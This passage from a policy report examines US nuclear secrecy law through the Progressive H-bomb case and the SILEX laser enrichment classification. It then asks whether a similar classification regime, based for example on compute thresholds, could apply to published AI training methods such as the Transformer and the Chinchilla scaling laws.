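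The Energy Department tried to warn every recipient that the letter was classified. When *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, looked ready to print it, the government got a restraining order from a San Francisco judge on 15 September. The next day *The Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin printed the letter in full. The government had not known that this newspaper had the letter, and no court order covered the newspaper.

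On 17 September the Justice Department dropped both cases, after trying for just over six months to keep Morland's article secret. The attempt had made the article famous, and The Progressive ran it as its cover story in November.

### Why the case settled no precedent

Warren had expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, but the information became public before the appeal was decided. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused to speed up the case, and in July the Supreme Court declined to order it to do so, reasoning that the magazine had caused some of the delay itself. The appeals court heard argument on 13 September, three days before the Hansen letter appeared in print. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), it dismissed the appeal on 1 October because there was nothing left to restrain.

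So the only rulings came from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and Warren never made his preliminary order final. He did not discuss the born classified doctrine directly, although he would have had difficulty granting the injunction without accepting something like it. Quist calls the case the only lawsuit over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to cooperate, though the government's brief action against *The Daily Californian* was similar.

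The two sides settled on 4 September 1980. Warren released about 95 per cent of the secret court documents and announced that the government would prosecute nobody. He refused to erase his orders from the record. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000, a sum that might lead a smaller publisher to accept the government's cuts.

### A law that nobody could enforce

Besides allowing the government to seek an injunction, the Act made disclosure a crime, with different requirements for private citizens and for people in the government's programme.

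| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by anyone, meant to cause harm | Intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation | Life in prison |
| Disclosure by anyone, with reason to expect harm | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine |
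| Disclosure by government scientists and others in the programme | That they knew, or had reason to believe, that the information was Restricted Data and the recipient was not cleared | A $2,500 fine |

Before 1979, the only reported court cases on disclosing Restricted Data under the two more serious offences involved espionage. Paul McCloskey, a Republican congressman from California who pressed officials on the Progressive case, reported that the Justice Department and the FBI had little hope of convicting private citizens. Prosecutors would have had to convince a jury that Morland or Hansen intended harm or had reason to expect it, though both said they were serving the public. Morland could also have argued that he had only repeated what government scientists had published, and pointed to the library shelves at Los Alamos.

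Some officials blamed the prosecutors instead. Bob Wilson, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, wrote in January 1980 that existing law was adequate but that the FBI and the Justice Department were reluctant to use it. The Justice Department dropped its inquiry about a year after the Hansen letter appeared.

At a hearing in March 1980, McCloskey asked Fygi whether the threat of the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases." When McCloskey suggested that the government was delaying a decision on prosecution to frighten scientists into silence, Fygi replied that this might be a consequence but was not a deliberate policy.

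Government scientists had more to fear than journalists, because the lesser offence needed no proof of harmful intent and they could also lose their jobs. Four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago complained to Senator John Glenn in an April 1979 letter that officials were misusing classification. The department classified the letter and released it only the day before the 1980 hearing, long after publications had printed it in full. Hugh DeWitt, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, wrote statements for the court and then faced an internal investigation into his handling of classified information. In January 1980 a security manager there noted that some people thought declassifying what DeWitt had disclosed would make a prosecution harder. McCloskey counted six government employees and three private citizens whose writings the department had classified,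 although the writers believed the information was already public.

The department's own statements had also given readers evidence that the article was accurate. Its usual policy was neither to confirm nor to deny published accounts of weapon design, but to win the injunction it had to persuade a judge that the article was accurate. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, stated in a public affidavit that the article described the basic principles correctly. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, swore that it went further than any other publication. Scientists at Livermore and Argonne told the committee that releasing these statements was itself a serious breach of security. Sewell had earlier said that officials had reviewed Rosengren's statement and found it unclassified. Any government that sues over a technical article has this problem, unless the court hears the evidence in secret.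 If the department had declined to check the article, foreign readers would have had only a freelance writer's claim that it was correct.

The case also showed how little the department could do before publication. Department witnesses told the committee, contrary to Quist's reading, that the Act did not forbid possessing Restricted Data. They added that requiring private researchers to submit papers for approval was particularly complex when those researchers had never had access to secrets. An author could therefore break the law by publishing, but had no duty to seek approval first. The department might never have seen Morland's article if the magazine and another person with an advance copy had not told officials about it.

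### Whether the Act worked

The Energy Department told the committee in a June 1980 letter that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism". It had gone to court twice and obtained an order each time. It blamed the eventual publication on "unfortunate factual developments" and warned that a major overhaul of the law could do harm.

McCloskey found this absurd. "It didn't suppress the information," he told the witnesses. The department was counting the court orders it had won, while McCloskey was asking whether the information had stayed secret. His standard is the right one for a law meant to stop the spread of weapons. An order that delayed a foreign programme by even a few months might still be worth something, but nobody has shown that this one did.

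Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for the press, told the committee that information once public "cannot effectively, let alone constitutionally, be later rebottled as a secret". He also objected that the government only had to show that the material belonged to a restricted category, when the Constitution required it to prove direct and immediate harm. He favoured exempting public information from the Act, provided the test was how widely people knew it, not whether an official had declassified it.

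Mary Cheh's objections were practical as well as legal. She argued that if one private citizen can work out a weapon's basic theory from public sources, so can others, including foreigners, and the country is safer knowing this. Enforcing secrecy over all private work would also mean reviewing every research project and newspaper article in the country. Cheh proposed that the government identify a few militarily important technologies and require a licence for research on them, so that companies would know in advance that their work was secret. The plan would suit fields where research needs a large laboratory, but it would not have stopped Morland, because he could do his research with just a library and a telephone.

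In December 1980, McCloskey introduced a bill that would have removed from Restricted Data anything already published or derived from published information. It would also have required proof of intent to cause harm before a court could punish a private citizen. Exempting derived information would have ruled out the claim that assembling public facts can create a secret, but it would also have protected a writer who assembled such facts into something dangerous. Congress did not change the definition of Restricted Data.

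## SILEX, a private enrichment process classified in 2001

After the Progressive case, the Energy Department could still treat privately funded work as Restricted Data. It did so in June 2001, this time with the owners' agreement, when it classified parts of SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation). An Australian company had invented this method of enriching uranium with lasers, and an American company was helping to develop it. SILEX was expected to enrich uranium at lower cost than centrifuges, so the case resembles a private company finding a cheaper way to train AI models.

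### Two governments prepare the ground

Silex Systems of Sydney began developing the process in 1992. In 1996 it sold USEC the rights to evaluate the process and develop it further. USEC ran the American diffusion plants, and the US government was preparing to privatise it. Both dates come from the Energy Department's notice in the Federal Register (2001), the US government's official gazette.

The two companies soon needed permission to work together, because American engineers might have to send nuclear secrets to Sydney and the 1979 agreement between the countries did not allow this. President Clinton's *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer* (1999) gave this as the reason for a separate treaty on SILEX alone. The two countries signed the *Agreement for Cooperation Between Australia and the United States of America* on 28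 October 1999. Silex Systems' own account, *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, dates the signing to May 2000, which may be when the agreement took effect.

Under the agreement, only people with security clearances could see Restricted Data about SILEX. Australia could do research on the process, but nobody could build an enrichment plant there unless the two governments amended the agreement. Neither country could use the technology for any military purpose, even though the United States was about to classify it because of its military significance. Clinton acknowledged to Congress that uranium enriched with SILEX could therefore never go into American warheads or naval reactors. The Energy Department would have to make sure that another enrichment method was available.

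On the day of the signing, the two governments also exchanged letters extending the agreement to information that Australians had already sent to the United States, if both governments later judged it to be Restricted Data. This was a practical solution to an awkward result of the born classified doctrine. On a strict reading, the companies might have been exchanging secrets since 1996, even though no one had identified the information as secret.

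*Output B Bilateral Safeguards*, part of an annual report by Australia's nuclear safeguards office (ASNO), describes the remaining steps. Detailed security arrangements took effect in September 2000. In May 2001 the two governments revised them and finished a joint classification guide, so that both would protect the technology to the same standard. The American decision followed in June, and according to Silex Systems, Australia classified the technology at the same time. Australia's part was essential because American law could not have silenced two inventors in Sydney, just as it could not have silenced Joliot-Curie in Paris in 1939.

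### A notice of five sentences

In a notice published on 26 June 2001, the Energy Department announced that its Secretary had classified "certain privately generated information concerning an innovative isotope separation process". The department described the information only as pertaining to "certain elements of the SILEX process".

The department disclosed that classified information existed and who held it, but did not name the elements, explain why they were dangerous or describe what the companies could still publish. The 1998 regulation did not require it to do so.

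Other laser researchers could not tell from the notice whether their work overlapped with the classified work, so the safe course was to ask. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission had told anyone who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it, so that officials could advise them on classification. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States, was still citing that procedure in 2013.

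### Why secrecy began partway

Laser enrichment was an old idea by 1992. Serious work began in the early 1970s, according to Power Magazine's *SILEX Process Promises Third-Generation Uranium Enrichment Technology for U.S* (2013). The Livermore weapons laboratory spent about $2 billion on a version that shines lasers on uranium vapour. The government picked this atomic vapour method in 1985 as a possible replacement for diffusion but stopped the work in 1999. The Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group recorded that a second American programme, which used molecules containing uranium instead of single uranium atoms, was approaching industrial scale when it ended in the mid-1980s.

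Much of the science was open throughout. Richard Lester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Physics World that he had written his doctorate on laser enrichment more than 30 years earlier, just as people were starting to worry that the technology could help spread weapons.

The basic principle of SILEX is public. The two uranium isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a tuned laser can give energy mainly to the molecules that contain uranium-235. Equipment then separates the gas into one stream richer in uranium-235 and one poorer in it. Official public accounts contain little more detail.

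The business arrangement was also public. The trade publication Photonics Online (2000) reported in February that Silex Systems had been developing a laser method since 1992 and that USEC was funding research into it. Clinton had already described the companies' contract to Congress. By 2001 officials could no longer hide the principle, the purpose or the owners, so they could classify only the engineering.

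This fitted the department's habit of leaving theory open and keeping engineering secret. The 1997 group had also proposed a "keystone approach", in which officials would classify only the minimum of key information, because protecting everything an adversary might use was impractical in a free society. Classifying "certain elements" seems to apply that idea.

The timing is harder to explain. The department's policy was to leave a new enrichment method unclassified until it looked practical, and the notice contained no evidence that SILEX had reached that point. Less than two years later, USEC (2003) announced that it was ending its funding. It acknowledged that SILEX could enrich uranium, but said the process was at an early stage and faced numerous technical hurdles.

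Both judgements can be right, because a method can become a security concern long before it makes business sense, as electromagnetic separation did in Iraq. SILEX was classified in 2001, but its developers did not complete a validated demonstration under plant-like conditions until October 2025.

But officials may simply have classified the process when their paperwork was ready. The agreement, the security arrangements, the joint guide and the Secretary's decision followed one another over 20 months, which looks more like a plan than a reaction to an alarming laboratory result. Without the technical record, outsiders cannot tell whether SILEX had crossed the threshold.

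### Why the owners agreed

Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, reported the decision on the day it was published, in *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (Secrecy News, 2001). An Energy Department official told him that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. Aftergood called it a highly unusual infringement of free speech. Because nobody challenged the decision, no court had to consider whether it was constitutional.

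The companies' reasons are not on the public record, but their interests are fairly clear. USEC's whole business depended on federal regulators. Silex Systems needed a foreign partner because the agreement ruled out a plant in Australia. A company that expects to license its process to one or two approved customers also loses little when the process becomes secret, and criminal law then protects it against leaks. The 1997 group had noticed that countries with expensive enrichment plants had commercial reasons to keep the technology controlled.

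An AI company that sells access to its models but keeps its training methods secret might make a similar calculation. Classification would be harder on it in one respect, because it would need clearances for a much larger staff, including people from other countries. A university group that depends on publishing would have strong reason to oppose classification.

The government also needed the owners' help to decide what to protect. The 1997 group had warned that after USEC became private, almost all the active experts on large-scale enrichment would work outside the government, and the department would lose the people who had advised it on classification. SILEX was unfamiliar and had been invented abroad, so officials probably had to learn which details mattered from the engineers whose work they were about to classify. Any agency that tried to classify a company's AI methods would depend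 on the company at least as much.

### A claim of uniqueness and its correction

For years Aftergood described SILEX as a one-off. In *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (2007), he called it "the rarest of birds" and the only known case in which the government had used the Atomic Energy Act in this way, and in a later post he again called it the first and only time.

He then published a correction in Secrecy News. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Energy Department's classification office, had told him of at least one other case, involving a technology similar to the atomic vapour method. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that officials had also considered some of KMS's laser fusion work in the early 1970s to be classified. Weston-Dawkes added that the department had a long history of approaching people in the private sector to tell them their work needed review.

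Aftergood noted that the disputes over Morland's article and similar writings differed because they concerned information that the government already held and had classified. SILEX was a new invention. Even so, an expert who had followed the subject closely for years had missed other private inventions that officials treated as secret. Before 1998 no regulation required the department to announce such decisions, and outsiders can find little evidence of one that a company accepts quietly, so the total number of cases is unknown.

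### What an open paper gave away

In a 2007 article, Aftergood drew attention to an unclassified paper on SILEX by John Lyman of the Los Alamos National Laboratory. The paper, whose reference number dates from 2005, four years after the classification, examined how much enrichment the process could achieve. A scientist at a weapons laboratory could therefore discuss the process publicly in some detail without covering the "certain elements".

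The critics Francis Slakey, a physicist at Georgetown University, and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, cited the paper in 2010 as public evidence that a SILEX plant might be hard to detect. The paper did not include an efficiency figure, so they had to rely on a company executive's 2006 estimate that SILEX would be between 1.6 and 16 times as efficient as early centrifuges. They wrote that this claim was impossible to verify. The low figure would be a modest improvement, but the high one would make it easier for a small country to hide an enrichment plant.

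Power Magazine reported in 2013 that people without access to the classified information still did not know how well laser enrichment worked in practice, including whether a plant would have to repeat the process many times. Space War's *Laser uranium enrichment technology* (2016) described a study by Ryan Snyder, a Princeton physicist, who found that new laser methods might offer a hard-to-detect route to weapons. It said only that SILEX "may be" an example. Outsiders could evidently analyse the general type of process, but they could not confirm what the company's equipment did.

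The information that officials chose to classify therefore stayed largely secret, but this is weak evidence that classification prevented anything. USEC had full access to the technology and still abandoned it, so a foreign government had little reason to spend heavily on finding the missing details. Secrecy also kept the performance figures from people trying to judge whether the process was dangerous.

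### South Korea's laser experiment

Laser enrichment spread independently of SILEX. In 2004 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, reported that South Korean scientists had enriched uranium with lasers without declaring it. They had done so in 2000, a year before SILEX was classified, using the atomic vapour method, and had produced less than a gram of enriched material.

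Classifying SILEX could not have prevented South Korea's experiment, which came earlier and used another technique whose basic principle was already published. According to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, the IAEA found that Iraq had also once had a secret laser enrichment programme. Slakey and Cohen counted more than 20 countries that had tried laser enrichment over two decades, without much success.

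That poor record can support either side. These countries may have failed because they lacked the engineering details, as the Energy Department assumes in its policy. Or the engineering may have been so difficult that publishing the details would have changed little, as USEC's experience suggests. South Korea's experiment was far too small to make a bomb, and an American researcher working at that scale would have been free to publish. Inspectors were concerned because South Korea had agreed to declare such work and had not.

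### Physicists ask for a risk assessment

After USEC withdrew, General Electric (GE) signed a licence agreement for SILEX in 2006. GE brought in the Japanese company Hitachi in 2007 and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, in 2008. Their joint venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), applied in June 2009 to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina.

Slakey and Cohen attacked the project in the journal *Nature* in March 2010. They argued that enrichment plants were becoming so cheap and small that satellites would hardly be able to find them, and that the savings were not worth this risk. In a longer article they worked out what consumers might gain:

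1. American reactors spent about 0.45 cents on fuel for each kilowatt-hour in 2007, and generated 806 billion kilowatt-hours. That comes to about $3.6 billion.
2. Enrichment accounted for roughly half of this, or $1.8 billion.
3. If lasers halved the cost of enrichment and suppliers passed on the whole saving, consumers would gain $900 million a year.
4. Divided among 113.6 million households, that is about 66 cents a month.

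Allowing for growth in nuclear power and higher uranium prices raised the estimated saving. But the company expected to win at most a quarter of the market within 15 years, which reduced the saving to no more than 45 cents a month.

The arithmetic reasonably supports the claim that lower bills alone could not justify the plant. But it omits the value of a domestic supply when American plants met only about 16 per cent of the country's demand for enriched uranium. Slakey and Cohen also do not quantify the risk, so a reader who thinks it is tiny could accept every step of their argument and still want the plant.

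Arms-control groups also objected. The Council for Livable World's *Prevent Nuclear Technology Leading to Nuclear Bombs* warned that a smaller and possibly cheaper technology would blur the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists was among the objectors, as Aftergood (2012) acknowledged in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*. Hudson Institute's *From Rags to Enriches* divided the critics' case into two arguments: that building SILEX in America would renew interest in laser enrichment around the world, and that secret laser plants would be harder to detect than centrifuge plants.

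Classification does not address the argument about renewed interest, because the government could hide how the machine worked but not the existence of a commercial plant selling fuel.

GE and Hitachi replied that weapons proliferation was not the NRC's business, and cited a 2005 decision in which the NRC had declined to consider it. Slakey and Cohen answered that the 2005 decision was based only on environmental law, and that the Atomic Energy Act gave the NRC a separate reason to consider proliferation because it requires the agency to refuse a licence that would harm national security. In August 2010, a GLE official said that SILEX plants would have detectable signatures, but did not say what they were. GLE told reporters that it had done its own assessment of the proliferation risk, and The National Interest reported that GLE cited the sensitive nature of the subject.

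In November 2010 the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, asked the NRC to require a proliferation assessment from every company that applied to build an enrichment plant. APS (2013) counted nearly 2,400 letters in support. The society took no position on SILEX.

The NRC issued GLE's licence on 25 September 2012, before deciding on the petition. James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The National Interest that he was not necessarily against the technology, but thought it "crazy" to let a company commercialise it before anyone had done a full analysis. He said nobody in the government was doing one.

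The NRC rejected the petition the following June. It reasoned in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that a company has no access to intelligence and so could not write a useful assessment. It held that judging such risks was a job for the State Department and other agencies. The State Department had already done this for SILEX in 1999, when the two countries negotiated their agreement. The NRC added that GLE had written its own assessment for corporate purposes and never submitted it.

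The NRC was right that a company is badly placed to assess foreign weapons programmes, and the company also has an obvious interest in the result. The reference to 1999 is less convincing, because officials then were assessing whether Australia and the United States could safely exchange a technology that was far from working at scale. The critics wanted to know how a finished American plant would affect other countries. The NRC's commissioners seem to have seen some merit in the objection. According to the memorandum *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), they approved the rejection but told staff to keep checking whether the rules were strong enough for technologies the agency had never licensed.

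### From a shelved plant to the 2026 licence

The plant licensed in 2012 was never built. In April 2016 GE and Hitachi announced that they wanted to leave the project, which NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing* attributes to new business priorities and a difficult market. Later that year the Energy Department gave the project a new purpose by agreeing to sell GLE more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium. This waste from the old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, still contained some uranium-235 that a more efficient process might recover.

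Silex Systems and Cameco arranged to buy out GE-Hitachi's stake in the American venture, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE). Silex Systems' *Global Laser Enrichment* gives the current ownership as 51 per cent Silex Systems and 49 per cent Cameco. The majority owner is thus the inventor's company, whose work the Energy Department had classified. In September 2026 Cameco agreed to buy all the output of a plant that GLE plans to build at Paducah.

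The NRC licensed that plant on 30 November 2026, after a 16-month review. NRC (2026) described it as the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, since nobody had built the one it licensed in 2012. GLE has yet to make a final investment decision (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant*, 2026). *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion and the planned start of production at 2030. At full capacity, the plant could supply 47 per cent of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025.

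The case for SILEX now rests more on fuel supply than on household bills. American waivers for Russian uranium imports end on 1 January 2028, and the government wants domestic plants to replace them. The critics' concerns remain. *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, notes that a laser plant could look like an ordinary industrial building and that many of its parts have civilian uses. Export controls on parts, which gave governments a further chance to slow Pakistan after Khan's theft, might therefore be less effective. The institute wants a comprehensive public assessment of the risks, much as the physicists did in 2010.

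Slakey and Cohen argued in 2010 that enrichment technologies usually reach hostile governments only after someone has proved them on an industrial scale. If they are right, SILEX was easier to keep secret during its first 24 years of classification because it was not yet worth stealing. The incentive to steal it rose with the successful demonstration in 2025 and will rise again if the plant at Paducah works.

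## The published methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

The developers of SILEX never published their engineering details, so officials still had something to classify nine years after the work began. Much of what goes into a modern AI model, by contrast, was public from the start. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024 with a long report on how it had trained the model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did the same for DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both reports name the earlier papers behind the companies' methods, so outsiders can trace each method to its first publication and ask whether an official would have had reason to keep it secret.

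Experiment size looks like the easiest test to apply. Officials can count chips, and a rule that covered only large experiments would not affect most universities.

### What the inventors spent

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods that Meta or DeepSeek used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The study also covers Llama 3's two predecessors and DeepSeek-V2, because the later models inherited much of their design. Five of the 36 methods appear in both companies' models. Some of the methods keep large numbers of chips busy or let a model handle longer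 texts, without reducing the amount of calculation.

For each method, Barnett added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper, including side experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The H100 is a convenient unit for this speed. It is an Nvidia chip that performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second, and many companies used it to train large models in those years.

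| Method | First paper | Calculation in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, a network design | June 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ operations | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | October 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| Rotary position embedding, which tracks word order | February 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, which balance model size against data | March 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | Not known |
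| FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory | May 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| FP8-LM, which trains with less precise numbers | October 2023 | 1 × 10²³ | 16 |

Researchers could have developed about half of the methods with no more than eight H100 chips, about as many as one server holds. Capping total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concluded that such caps alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress. On the same evidence, American limits on chip exports would probably not stop rival countries from inventing new methods.

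The two measures identify different methods. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no calculation, because they perform the same arithmetic in a better order and their inventors only had to check that it ran faster. But some of the nine, such as ZeRO, needed a lot of hardware for that check.

Among methods that needed more than negligible computation, the total computation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. At that pace, the typical new method would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028, so a threshold that misses half of past methods might miss fewer future ones. That would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train the leading models of 2025.

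Barnett acknowledges several limits to the study. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so each discovery took more compute than the papers report, although researchers with fewer chips might have needed less. The study counts the paper that introduced a method and often misses later work showing that the method held up at scale. It also leaves out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything after pretraining.

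Hardware figures are published for only 23 of the 36 methods, and they are missing for six of the seven whose experiments used the most computation. The finding about eight H100s is therefore biased towards methods whose experiments used less computation. The finding about total computation is more reliable because it covers all 36.

Twelve of the 36 methods came entirely from outside the United States, six of them from China. The Chinese share is probably inflated, because companies tend to cite their own work and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for its model. Still, American secrecy rules could not have bound the British, German, Canadian or Singaporean researchers on the list.

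### Savings that appear only at scale

Barnett counts a method that saves a few per cent of compute the same as one that saves 99 per cent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gains from individual methods. Tadepalli relied on an earlier version of their study.

Researchers began with a small Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. An official who combined the claims in separate papers would therefore overestimate what a rival could gain from reading them all.

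The researchers then compared Transformers with the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The projected advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and, for the switch to an early kind of Transformer, 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

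The second important change was a correction to advice that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 on how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They got the balance wrong, but they had worked with small models, where the wrong balance performed almost as well as the right one. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study made the correction in March 2022, with experiments that used about 2,600 times as much computation as those in the Transformer paper. The correction gave about a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets and very little at small ones.

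Together, these two changes account for about ten of the nearly twelve doublings in efficiency that the study could explain between 2012 and 2023. The current version puts the total gain at 3,360-fold, about half the earlier figure. The size of that revision shows how heavily the total depends on projection, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better tuning might have improved the LSTM at larger sizes, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. They did not test improvements in training data or anything introduced after 2023.

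It is also unclear whether large-scale savings are a permanent feature of AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best with large compute budgets because their budgets were growing. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have looked for methods that work best with small budgets. Barnett makes a similar guess about how researchers would respond to strict caps on compute.

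DeepSeek offers a partial test because American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which used superior chips but performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, which excludes the experiments before the final training run. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek made very good use of published methods and added several of its own.

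### What a size threshold would have caught

If a government had classified the results of any AI experiment that used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware, about half of the methods with known hardware would have stayed open, by Barnett's estimate. These include the Transformer, by far the most valuable method in Gundlach's study. Even a threshold of one H100 would not have covered the Transformer, because its inventors used less than a tenth of an H100's worth of hardware. At its full rated speed, one H100 could do all the calculation in their paper in about 11 hours.

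A threshold that low would cover thousands of university groups, and the government would have few ways to check them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks even eight H100s are "effectively undetectable".

Gundlach's results support starting classification later, at the large experiment that shows a method is worth using, much like the Energy Department's threshold for isotope separation. In AI, the method would stay public and the government would classify the evidence that it works at scale. A rival could still read 1,000 papers but would have to find out for itself which ten matter. That would take many chips, so the case for this rule is stronger against countries that cannot buy them.

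Such a rule would have suited the Chinchilla correction, because the valuable information came from the large experiments. It would have done much less to protect the Transformer, because the design was already public and any company with enough chips could test it.

A government might instead classify by the size of the saving. Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than twofold, whereas the Transformer saved 7.9-fold even on a small scale, so a threshold of fivefold would have singled it out. Two problems stand in the way:

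- Savings depend on what a new method is compared with. In one example from the study, a series of models improves by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. A company could pick whichever comparison kept its work unclassified.
- Authors may compare a new method with a badly tuned old one. Researchers long thought that one standard training procedure was inferior for Transformers, until later work found only a small difference with the right settings. Officials would flag many apparent breakthroughs of this kind, and they would have missed the Chinchilla correction, which looked unimportant at small scale.

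### The Transformer, date by date

Google researchers posted the Transformer paper on 12 June 2017. They had run their experiments on one machine with eight chips and focused mainly on language translation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the design |
| June 2018 | OpenAI uses it in the first GPT, with 117 million parameters |
| October 2018 | Google publishes BERT, a Transformer that many other researchers adopt |
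| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and at first withholds the full model |
| October 2019 | Google begins using BERT in its search engine |
| January 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish evidence that performance improves predictably with compute |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

June 2017 is too early for classification to begin, because "Attention Is All You Need" still looked like an advance in machine translation. To stop its publication, a government would have needed a rule that treated such advances as possible weapons research.

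In February 2019, OpenAI became the first developer to publicly treat a large Transformer as dangerous. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading text, so it released a smaller version with a description of the design and withheld the full model until November. The company saw a risk in the finished model but not in the method, which was already widely used.

The strongest candidate for a starting point is the first half of 2020. In January, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave reasons to expect that larger Transformers would keep getting better, and GPT-3 then showed it at a scale few organisations could afford. People inside OpenAI presumably knew some months earlier, since they were running the experiments. Everyone else got the evidence almost three years after the Transformer was published, when Google's search engine was already using it.

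A government that followed the 1960 approach to centrifuges could then have left the 2017 design public and classified "new and improved" versions. By Gundlach's estimate, at 2023 budgets, the switch to the Transformer was equivalent to a 352-fold increase in compute, while the Chinchilla correction and all the smaller changes together were equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Classification could have protected that tenfold gain, which would let 1,000 chips do the work of 10,000. But a rival with only the 2017 paper would already have had most of the benefit, as Kemp argues countries with only Zippe's report did.

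This comparison leaves out improvements that the study did not measure, such as the training of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this training was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. A classification line drawn in 2020 would have covered this kind of training.

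### Which laboratories still publish

Google's decision to publish its design in 2017 became a warning to other companies. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on scientific publishing by AI start-ups, quotes Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, who pointed out that Google had patented parts of the design but nobody paid for it. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, contrasted this with the pharmaceutical industry, where a company can publish a discovery and rely on a patent to protect it.

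Google DeepMind has since tightened its rules on publishing research. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, researchers said that managers had sometimes held their papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The restrictions covered sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and comparisons with competitors that made it look bad. A security agency would have no reason to suppress such comparisons, so company secrecy and state secrecy would protect different things.

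OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. The company gave competition and safety as reasons. Also in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Both companies still publish other kinds of research, and in August 2025 OpenAI released a model that anyone could download.

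The Chinese report also describes a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues. They looked for scientific papers by 317 AI companies that had been valued at more than $1 billion while private. More than half of the companies had never taken a leading role in a paper, and only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more. The study did not count blog posts or technical reports, in which AI companies often announce their work, so it is better evidence of a retreat from journals and conferences than of secrecy.

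Several Chinese companies have remained more open. DeepSeek published the training method of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and again in *Nature* that September. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai also issued technical reports on their main models that year. Webster (2026) found in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that all three were still releasing models for anyone to download. Moonshot announced its very large Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, and Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that it planned to release the full model ten days later. Releasing the model helps Moonshot, which did not have enough chips to meet demand, because other organisations can run K3 on their own.

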